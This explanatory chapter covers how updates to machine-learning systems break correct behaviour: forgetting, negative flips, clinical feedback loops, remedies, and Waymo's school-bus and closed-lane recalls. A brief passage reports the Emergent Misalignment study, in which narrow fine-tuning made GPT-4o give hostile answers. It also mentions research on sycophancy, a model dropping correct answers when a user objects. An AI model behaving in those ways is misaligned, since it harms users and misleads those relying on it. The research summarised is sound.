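Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the average loss on the old data and $L_{\text{new}}$ the average loss on the added data. The *gradient* of a loss is a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training on the new data changes the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, where $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the new loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For a small step, the two losses change by about

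$$\Delta L_{\text{new}}\approx-\eta\;g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{new}},\qquad \Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\;g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The new loss falls because a list multiplied by itself this way never gives a negative number, but the old loss can rise or fall.

Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of its loss on old cases is (1, 0), the gradient of its loss on new cases is (−1, 1), and the learning rate is 0.1. A training step on the new cases raises the first weight by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The loss on new cases falls by about 0.2, but the loss on old cases rises by about 0.1 because it increases with the first weight. If the gradient on new cases were (1, 1) instead, the step would reduce both losses.

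A network that has finished training is usually close to a minimum of its old loss, where the old gradient is nearly zero. The formula then predicts no damage, but it holds only for small steps. As the weights move further, the curvature of the old loss takes over. Ignoring interactions between weights, the old loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,\delta_i^2,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the distance that weight $i$ has moved and $h_i$ is the curvature in that direction. If one weight has a curvature of 10 and another 0.1, moving the first by 1 raises the old loss by 5, and moving the second by 1 raises it by 0.05. Training on the new data alone takes no account of this difference.

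*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced a method that does, called *elastic weight consolidation*. It minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on weight $i$ and stands in for the curvature. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the new loss is $\tfrac12(\delta_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(\delta_2-1)^2$, so that it would be zero if both weights moved by 1. With importances of 10 and 0.1 and $\lambda=1$, the first weight moves by only 0.09 and the second by 0.91. The old loss rises by 0.08 instead of 5.05, but the new loss falls only from 1 to 0.42. Nearly all of what remains comes from the first weight, which both tasks need.

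Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original paper under the same title, training networks on a series of tasks with scrambled or rotated handwritten digits. They also found much less forgetting but slightly worse learning on the new tasks.

### Forgetting, flips and deliberate unlearning

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a large loss of earlier abilities when engineers train a network on new data. It typically occurs when they train on one task after another without the old examples. A *negative flip* is a single case that the old version got right and the updated version gets wrong. Negative flips can occur even when average accuracy improves and no entire ability disappears.

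In *machine unlearning*, engineers deliberately remove the influence of chosen training examples. *MLHOps* (2023) gives two reasons for doing this in healthcare: protecting patients' privacy and removing noisy or corrupted data. Tanno and colleagues' method for erasing harmful examples serves the second purpose. The simplest way to unlearn is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted examples, but this is slow and also causes negative flips.

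*Update regression* is a wider term for the loss of correct behaviour through any update, whether or not engineers retrained a network. It includes losses caused by software changes such as Waymo's school-bus update.

### A hundred fewer errors, 250 new ones

Suppose the engineers test two versions of the detector on the same 10,000 cases, and errors fall from 500 to 400. A comparison case by case could look like this:

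| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,250 | 250 |
| Old version wrong | 350 | 150 |

In an example with 10,000 cases, retraining raises a network's accuracy from 95 to 96 percent. It fixes 350 errors but breaks 250 cases that the old version got right, so most of the remaining errors are new. The *negative flip rate* measures how often an update breaks cases in this way. Here it is 2.5 percent if the denominator is all cases, or 2.6 percent if it is the 9,500 cases that the old version got right. Both denominators are in use.

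The engineers then need to know where the flips are. The update is probably an improvement if they are scattered evenly over the test set, but probably not if 150 of them are pictures of children. Retraining without the added data, the same control that tests whether a repair worked, would show how many flips occur even without that data.

The comparison can still miss cases where the updated network classifies a picture correctly but fails on slightly altered versions that the old network classified correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats these losses of robustness as a separate kind of negative flip.

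### Why retraining from scratch still causes flips

Engineers could train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together. The loss then includes every old example throughout training, so the network has no later phase in which to forget them. Negative flips, where the new network gets wrong an example the old one got right, still occur because the loss is an average, and many different sets of errors give the same average.

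In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks for ImageNet that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but on 10.4 percent of the test pictures only one of them was right. Replacing one network with the other would therefore introduce errors on 5.2 percent of the pictures and correct errors on another 5.2 percent, with no new data and no change in accuracy. This is another example of underspecification, like the fifty copies of ResNet-50 that differed on pixelated pictures.

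A little probability shows which cases are at risk. Let $p_i$ be the chance that training with a random seed produces a network that gets picture $i$ right. Two independent trainings then produce a negative flip on that picture with probability

$$p_i\,(1-p_i).$$

The chance that retraining flips a picture from right to wrong is zero if every network gets the picture right or every network gets it wrong. It is highest, at 25 percent, if each network has a 50 percent chance of getting the picture right. A flip rate of 5.2 percent would result if about a fifth of the pictures had these even odds and the networks were all right or all wrong on each of the others. More data removes flips only if it makes networks consistently right or consistently wrong on the pictures that had even odds.

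Replacing a network with a more accurate one also causes flips. When Yan and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 with a larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.2 to 25.9 percent, but 4.9 percent of the pictures flipped from right to wrong, which means that about 9 percent flipped from wrong to right. Starting from the old weights reduced flips only a little. When they doubled the training data, the flip rate was 4.0 percent for a network trained from scratch and 3.3 percent for one that started from the old weights, but the second network made more errors overall, 24.9 percent against 23.7.

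Adding new labels did the most damage. Yan and colleagues trained one network on 500 kinds of object and another on 1,000, and tested both on the original 500. The flip rate was 8.1 percent, and the error rate rose from 19.3 to 23.7 percent, because each picture now had 1,000 possible labels instead of 500. Similarly, if the shuttle's engineers gave electric scooters their own label, the detector could start classifying some pedestrians as scooter riders.

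Current language models also lose correct behaviour when they are updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates within several families of open models with seven to nine billion weights. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

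Sheng and Lu looked for a sign that could identify flips without knowing the right answer. Low confidence in the new version worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, it was more often useful to also compare the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text. No sign was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. Yan and colleagues had similarly found that flips in photograph classification tended to have high uncertainty, but not enough to distinguish them clearly from other pictures.

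### Users who trust the old version

People learn where a system is reliable, and an update can make what they learned wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions about elderly patients. The developers replace the 95 percent accurate program with one that is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor has no reason to start checking the predictions for those patients.

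To measure this effect, Bansal and colleagues paid people to play a game in which an assistant called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing if they chose to have the right answer computed instead. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as misjudging all blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85 percent.

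When the update introduced no new kinds of error, players earned more. When it did, players earned less, until they learned the new pattern, than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80 percent accuracy. This follows from the payoffs. A player who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new Marvin errs on 15 percent of objects, and two-thirds of those errors are on objects where the player has learned to trust it. If the player carries on as before, the average falls to 1.2 cents.

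The players saw the result of each decision at once, so they could relearn quickly. A doctor may find out weeks later, or never, that a discharged patient came back. But the players could not judge the objects independently, whereas a doctor might notice that a prediction makes no sense.

Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates on real data by training one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. When they used logistic regression to predict deaths in hospital, the second model had a higher AUC (0.77, up from 0.68) but was right on only 40 percent of the cases that the first had got right. With a simple neural network, the figure was 76 percent. A 25-fold increase in data is a drastic update, so routine retraining would probably lose fewer correct predictions.

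### Patients for whom the update has no data

Updating a model can harm people about whom it has gained no new information. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) examined models that rank emergency patients by their risk three hours after arrival. They added laboratory results, which only some patients had, and compared this update with ordinary retraining on the old inputs. Each model flagged the 20 percent of patients it ranked as most likely to need admission. The table shows the share of admitted patients without laboratory results whom each model flagged.

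| | Ordinary retraining | Update with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, 78,475 visits | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second hospital, 100,000 visits | 22.6% | 4.9% |

The updated list caught more admitted patients overall. But its length was fixed, so sick patients with laboratory results pushed others off the list as they moved up. When Siddappa and colleagues replaced the laboratory results with random noise, the effect disappeared. They used linear and tree models, but the same displacement would occur with a neural network.

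It is debatable whether the updated scores were wrong. They were better calibrated for patients without results, and doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem less ill. Still, an alert could make the most difference for a seriously ill patient whom nobody has tested. Siddappa and colleagues found that separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results restored most or all of the lost detections, with almost no drawbacks and without changing the model.

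### Fine-tuning and unfamiliar inputs

Fine-tuning a pretrained network can improve it on familiar data but make it worse on unfamiliar data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares fine-tuning all the layers with training only a new last layer. Fine-tuning does better on data like the training set, but it can do worse under a large distribution shift.

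This happens because fine-tuning changes the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, and the last layer then fits the changed features. A network with three weights can show this. Its feature is $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and its output is $v$ times the feature. The right output is $x_1+x_2$, and pretraining has already found the ideal values $b_1=b_2=1$, so the engineers only need to find $v=1$. Suppose they start from $v=0$ and fine-tune all the weights in very small steps, using only training examples in which $x_2=0$.

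Training stops when $v\,b_1=1$, because the output is then correct for every training example. Both $v$ and $b_1$ grow during training, and because the steps are small, $v^2-b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of −1, so they end at $b_1\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$. The weight $b_2$ has not moved, because no training example involved it, so an unfamiliar input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ gets an output of 0.79 instead of 1. If the engineers had trained only $v$, it would have reached 1 and the outputs for both kinds of input would be correct.

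The paper's remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the small example, the loss is already zero when fine-tuning begins, so the weights don't change. In the paper's experiments, training in this order gave better accuracy than fine-tuning alone on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Narrow fine-tuning can also remove safety behaviour from a language model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect vanished when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so interference from learning to write bad code cannot fully explain it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational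 Updating* (2026) reports that training a model not to abandon correct answers when a user merely objects can also make it worse at correcting wrong answers when the user supplies relevant evidence. Developers therefore have to test for both problems.

### Medical models that change their own training data

A hospital model's predictions influence treatment, treatment influences outcomes, and those outcomes become the labels for the next round of training. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from predictions that prevent the outcome they forecast.

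An example of a self-fulfilling prediction concerns ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model gives transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 percent chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining on these records, the model puts the chance for such patients at zero, even if better machines could by then save some of them.

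In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used 31,269 intensive-care records to simulate a feedback loop in which a model's errors change the labels it is later retrained on. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the doctor trusted it, they changed the patient's label to "died". When doctors trusted every prediction, the false-alarm rate rose with each update. One type of model, updated every year, ended up with a lower AUC than a copy left unchanged since 1997. Without the loop, yearly updates were much better than none.

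The problem may also not show up in AUC, which stayed stable for logistic regression while false alarms rose. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with normal care, and the model wrongly flags 180 of them, or 20 percent. If doctors withhold treatment from those 180 and they all die, the records contain no false alarms. If engineers then use these records to reset the alarm threshold to allow 20 percent false alarms, they will lower it until the model flags 144 of the other 720 survivors. The model may rank patients exactly as before, but it now flags 36 percent of those who would have survived with normal care. Adam and colleagues reset their threshold on old and new records together, which slows this drift. They call their simulation a worst case, and in some of their models false alarms rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model less.

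A model that prevents deaths creates the opposite error. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would die, and the model's alarm leads doctors to save half of them. The new records show 20 deaths per 100. A model retrained on those records estimates the risk at 20 percent. If the alarm threshold is 30 percent, it stops raising the alarm for these patients, and deaths return to 40 per 100. The asthma pattern arose in the same way, except that the doctors' own judgement had triggered the extra care.

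Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effect of retraining using intensive-care records and models that had to catch 90 percent of deaths. They assumed that 5 percent of correct alarms prevented a death. After one retraining, *specificity*, the share of survivors without a false alarm, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms among 1,000 survivors would rise from 560 to 730. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports that a model lost between 9 and 39 percent of its specificity after one retraining.

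Prevented deaths may not explain all of this loss, because the simulation also assumed that 1 percent of the patients the model had correctly judged safe died of neglect. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would otherwise die, a model with these error rates would prevent about four or five deaths and cause about four. The deaths it caused would be among patients who looked healthy, and a model can catch such cases only by flagging many healthy-looking people. The results fit this explanation, since over all rounds of retraining, average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5 percent of correct alarms prevented a death, but only a little further, to 0.41, when 50 percent did.

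Using one model can also degrade a new model that predicts a different outcome. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, which often precedes death. When half of its correct alarms prevented the injury, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the records disappeared, and a new model for predicting deaths had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63.

Feedback can even prompt unnecessary retraining. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated doctors who acted on a model's warnings and prevented the outcomes. The model's measured AUC dropped although its predictions were as good as before, and a hospital that mistook the drop for worse predictions might replace a model that was saving lives.

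Hospitals can record which patients received care because of a prediction, then leave those patients out of the retraining data or add the information as an input. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, this did not restore specificity. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs recent data from care without the model. But to collect such data, a hospital must treat some patients without a tool it believes is helpful. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, so that a lower death rate under intensive care does not look like a lower risk. Ideally, these models use data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, they depend on strong assumptions about why each patient received a treatment.

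### What each remedy preserves and what it costs

*Replay* mixes old examples into the new training data. In the example with two weights, adding the old gradient (1, 0) to the new one (−1, 1) gives (0, 1). A step using this gradient leaves the old loss unchanged and lowers the new loss by 0.1 instead of 0.2. Replay preserves average performance on the cases the stored examples cover. It also slowed the rise in false alarms in Adam and colleagues' simulation, because the original records predate the model's influence. Replay requires storage and longer training, and a hospital may have to delete the records for privacy. Replay does not prevent individual flips, which occur even when engineers retrain on all the data.

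Weight penalties such as elastic weight consolidation need no old examples once engineers have computed each weight's importance, but engineers must store the old weights and one importance value per weight. The protection is approximate and weakens as the weights move away from their old values. These penalties cannot be used if the new network has a different architecture, because its weights have no old counterparts.

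*Distillation* trains the new network to imitate the outputs of the old one, so the two can have different architectures. Ordinary distillation also copies the old network's errors. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed *focal distillation*, which adds this term to the loss for each training picture:

$$(\alpha+\beta\,c_i)\cdot\tfrac12\,\lVert s^{\text{new}}(x_i)-s^{\text{old}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $s$ is the list of raw scores, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old network got picture $i$ right and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$, imitating the old network counts six times as much on pictures it got right as on pictures it got wrong. The table shows the results, in percent, of replacing one ResNet-18 with another on ImageNet.

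| Method | Errors of new version | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| Extra weight on pictures the old network got right | 29.34 | 5.72 |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12 | 3.90 |
| Focal distillation | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| Ensembles of 16 networks, old and new | 25.98 | 1.70 |

Bansal and colleagues, who proposed the method in the second row, found that it often made updates to their small models more compatible, with little loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues found that it raised the flip rate from 7.8 to 11.1 percent on a collection of wildlife photographs. They suspect that a large network memorises the pictures given extra weight, which doesn't improve its performance on new ones.

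Focal distillation reduces negative flips partly by preventing changes in general, including corrections of old errors. In the upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, it reduced negative flips from 4.89 to 2.92 percent but, judging by the error rates, also reduced corrections from 9.28 to 6.63 percent. For every new error it prevented, it also prevented about 1.35 corrections. It is therefore worthwhile only if a new error does at least 1.35 times as much harm as an old one, which may well be the case where users or other parts of a system have adapted to the old errors.

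An ensemble reduces flips because averaging cancels much of the luck in each training run. If each network has a 70 percent chance of getting a picture right, replacing one network with another flips the answer from right to wrong 21 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 such networks is right 95 percent of the time, and replacing one group of 15 with another causes a flip less than 5 percent of the time. However, all the networks must run on every picture, and a shuttle's computer may be too slow for that. The full benefit also requires the old version to have been an ensemble.

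*Weight averaging* sets each weight somewhere between its old and new values. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes 2024 work by Schumann and colleagues that uses it to reduce negative flips while keeping the gains of an update. If both losses are bowl-shaped between the two sets of weights, with the old weights at the bottom of one bowl and the new weights at the bottom of the other, the halfway point keeps three quarters of the improvement and a quarter of the damage. Averaging adds no computation when the network is in use. However, it requires two networks with the same architecture, and it generally works only if the new one started from the old one's weights, because averaging networks trained from different random weights usually gives a useless network.

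Engineers can also keep the old version running. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that choose between the old and new answers, or merge them, for each case. Sheng and Lu tested a method that sends risky cases back to the old model, but its success depends on a warning sign that works for the task. A shuttle can simply brake whenever either version detects someone, because missing a person is much worse than braking for nothing. If all the errors in the earlier example were missed pedestrians, this rule would miss 150 people instead of 400. The shuttle would need twice the computing power and would brake for both versions' false alarms.

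## Two robotaxi recalls and the rules for changing deployed systems

An update can break correct behaviour even without retraining, and a fix can work on the cases that prompted it but fail on others. Waymo's two recalls of its driverless taxis, the first involving school buses and the second closed freeway lanes, provide evidence on both problems. A software *recall* is a formal report to NHTSA of a safety defect, together with a remedy. Waymo owns the cars and installs the new software itself, so no car has to go to a workshop.

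### The update that set stopped cars moving again

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a folding sign on its side) is out, because children may be crossing the road.

Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the feature began causing problems around school buses only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

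Neither component had to be faulty by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature moves the car whenever the predicted probability that a bus driver wants to leave is above 50 percent. If the old method gave a loading bus 10 percent and the new one gives it 60 percent, the car now moves, even though the new method could still be more accurate over all road users. The update amounted to a distribution shift inside the software, because the feature began to receive predictions unlike those it had received before.

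The case is an update regression. It is not evidence of catastrophic forgetting, because Waymo did not say whether the prediction method is a neural network or whether engineers had retrained one.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo later identified this as the first known event of its kind. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes what may be the same event. A Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and down its left side, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October.

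That month, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. The recall, filed in December, covered 3,067 vehicles.

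### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened RQ26006, a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

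The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the later period is much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and nearly 51 weeks passed between the end of the rollout and the query. If NHTSA had counted 18 incidents in the first period and 22 in the second, for example, the rate would have fallen from 2 a week to about 0.4. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. But the later incidents show that the fix did not remove every cause.

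Waymo's reply is weaker than it sounds. A car can pass a bus without getting a citation, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer and a decision to issue a ticket. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, so there have been far fewer chances for a citation since March than there would be in the same number of school months.

Some of the early evidence that the fix had failed is also weaker than it seems. School Bus Fleet quotes a letter in which the Austin school district complained of five violations after Waymo's reassurances of 5 November 2025. The rollout began that day, so cars still running the old software could have committed them. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports a violation on 1 December, when every car already had the fix.

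The August release may not explain all the earlier incidents either. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards. If any of these happened before the release, the cars had another problem with school buses that undoing the August change would not solve.

### A remote assistant's wrong answer

One incident after the fix had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove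 past the extended stop arms.

Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hit. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The car's initial behaviour was correct, so this incident is no evidence that the August fault had returned. The open question is how much weight the software should give a human answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software puts the probability of active signals at 90 percent and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. Before the answer, the odds in favour of active signals are 9 to 1. A "No" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, which leaves odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 16 percent. A one-in-six chance that the signals are active, and that children may therefore be crossing, is far too high to justify driving on when the car can wait a little longer.

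A better prediction network would not have prevented this. Waymo could instead require a second person to confirm the answer, or keep the car stopped whenever its sensors still detect flashing lights. Either rule would sometimes delay traffic behind a car that had mistaken another vehicle for a school bus.

### Closed freeway lanes

The second failure occurred in several rounds. The table combines Waymo's NHTSA filing for the first recall with accounts of the second by Rivers, Claims Journal and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

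| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, installs new software from 16 June and begins to resume freeway service on 25 June |
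| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updates the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed | California bans Waymo from its freeways, Waymo stops freeway driving nationwide and files a second recall |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a car that tried to get past a police cruiser slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The first recall, 26E035, covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The second, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation system. Waymo was still working on its remedy in late November.

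Unlike the school-bus fault, this one has no known link to a particular update. The first recall covers systems dating back to March 2022. Waymo gave two causes. One, the failure to recognise construction zones, could come from a gap in training coverage, since Knutsson notes in *Waymo recalls robotaxi over construction-zone risk* that public freeway rides began only in November 2025. But Waymo has not described its training data, and more images of traffic cones would not fix the other cause, which was giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

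The June software was meant to correct both causes, and it also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The entries in October and November show that it did not prevent all further incidents, but the reason is unclear. The fix may have worked only for closures like those in the spring. Thirteen cars are a small sample, and they probably entered even fewer different closures, because the entries happened on just three days. The seven cars in May may all have driven into the same roadworks. If the engineers tested mainly on those scenes, good results would have been weak evidence that the fix worked at other sites.

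The entries of 9 November count against the idea that the autumn closures were all of a new kind, since cones had marked the closed lanes in May too. A later release could also have undone a fix that had worked. The recall accounts list no entries between 25 June and 30 September, a period of 98 days, and eleven in the next 40. If the list is complete and the rate had been constant, the probability that all eleven would fall in the last 40 days is

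$$\left(\frac{40}{138}\right)^{11}\approx 0.000001.$$

Cars that enter the same closure are not independent, but even four independent episodes would have only a 0.7 percent chance of all falling in that period. So something may have changed in the autumn, such as the software, the amount of freeway driving, the number of roadworks or the share of sixth-generation cars. The list may also be incomplete, since a recall filing need not include every earlier event.

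Waymo could separate some of these explanations by running the June software on the October scenes in simulation. If the June version also enters the closed lanes, its fix did not generalise to them. If it stays out but the October version enters, an update in between caused a regression.

### Whether a good crash record settles the matter

Waymo says that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports a company statement that they also have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Waymo reported no collisions from the August fault or the closed-lane events behind the second recall. These facts are relevant, but they help little in understanding either failure.

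NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the fleet covered about 18 million miles in the nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use. Suppose a car passing a loading school bus has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a child. Twelve such events would cause 0.012 injuries on average. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 14 reported injuries over the same distance. An increase of 0.012 would be too small to detect in the crash record, even though a one-in-a-thousand risk each time is much too high.

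Twelve citations in 18 million miles is one per 1.5 million miles, but this rate doesn't show how often the car drove past a loading bus when it encountered one. Waymo has not published that share. The 12 cited events would be one in a thousand encounters if the fleet had 12,000, and one in ten if it had 120. Failures involving closed lanes should also be measured per encounter, since most freeway miles contain no closure.

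The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that robotaxis can safely enter closed lanes, which roadworkers rely on being empty. If the eleven autumn incidents were independent, having no collisions would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24 percent per incident.

The crash record matters more for deciding what to do about the failures. If Waymo's figures are right, and passengers who could not get a Waymo drove themselves, taking the whole fleet off the road might cause more injuries than it prevented. Human drivers pass school buses too, as five did in Austin. But this is only an argument against withdrawing the service altogether. It doesn't justify letting a car drive past a bus when it could wait, or continuing to use freeways before the cars can reliably recognise a closed lane.

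### Scenario tests and silent running

Companies have several ways to catch such failures before or soon after a release. One is a *regression suite*, a fixed set of scenes, each with a required outcome, that every new version must pass. If engineers group the scenes by scenario and require a pass in each group, good results on ordinary traffic cannot compensate for failures around school buses.

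A test suite could have caught the August fault if it included loading buses and each test continued until the stop arm folded in. Because the cars slowed or stopped at first, a test that ended at that point would have passed them. The fault arose from an interaction between the prediction method and another feature, so testing the method alone might also have missed it. The suite would also need many scenes. If the new version drove off in one of every 100 encounters, a suite of 50 independent bus scenes would miss the fault 61 percent of the time, and a suite of 300 would miss it 5 percent of the time.

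A test suite built from past failures is less useful for catching new ones. Scenes from Phoenix, where cars drove past signs on ramps, would not have tested whether a car on the freeway would steer between cones into the next lane. To cover such cases, engineers would have to simulate scenes with different sign and cone positions, lighting and surrounding traffic. To cover the January incident, they would also have to include scenes in which the remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

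In *silent running*, or shadow mode, the new version receives the same sensor data as the old one, but only the old version controls the car. Engineers record where the two would have acted differently. With the August fault, the old version would have kept the car waiting behind the bus while the new version computed that it should go. One such disagreement would have been enough to start an investigation. But a silent trial in July would have encountered few school buses, however many miles it covered.

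Silent running can't reliably show what would happen after the two versions diverge. If the new version would have moved off while the real car stayed stopped at the bus, the car's cameras no longer record what the new version would have encountered. Comparing the versions also misses any mistake they both make, and both would probably make the same mistake with the closed lanes. Engineers would need an independent record of closures, such as road authorities' plans, to find places where both versions would have driven into a closed lane.

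### Staged release, rollback and narrower limits

In a *staged release*, a company first installs a new version on a few cars and continues only if they do well. This limits the harm from a bad release, but a small group of cars may never encounter a rare situation. Suppose Waymo had installed the August release on 5 percent of its fleet for four weeks. Those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles. At one citation per 1.5 million miles, they would have had a 77 percent chance of receiving no citation.

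A company can improve those odds by watching for milder and more frequent signs of trouble. Waymo found the 22 September event, which led to no citation, through its own monitoring. An alert whenever a car moves while a stop arm is out would not require a police officer to see it happen, but it would depend on the software detecting the arm.

Staging also has a drawback when the new version fixes a known fault. Waymo took 12 days to install the school-bus fix, and its cars received at least one more citation during that time. Updating every car at once would have removed the fault sooner but would have exposed the whole fleet to any new fault in the fix.

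A *rollback* restores the previous version. By Waymo's account, the school-bus fault appeared only with the August release, so restoring the earlier version would have removed it. The first known event came 44 days before Waymo began to install the fix and 56 days before it finished. Waymo's engineers did not identify the cause until October, but to roll back they needed only to suspect the release. A rollback also brings back every fault that the release had corrected, so it needs testing too. For the closed lanes, no earlier version was known to be safe.

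Narrowing the operational design domain is the quickest control to take effect, and the least precise. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, May and November, and also narrowed the domain in the flood recall. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever the fault in its software. Deciding when to lift the restriction is harder. Waymo lifted it after the changes that followed the April entries and again after the June update, and both times more cars entered closed lanes.

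Austin's school district asked for a similar limit, with Waymo's cars staying off the road while children were picked up and dropped off, according to an email to Waymo from Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined and said its updated cars did better than human drivers in such situations. The restriction would have prevented most encounters with loading buses, including the one in January at 7:55 a.m., but it would also have taken the taxis away from commuters for several hours a day. Routing cars away from known bus stops at those times would have disrupted service less, though cars could still have encountered buses on unfamiliar routes.

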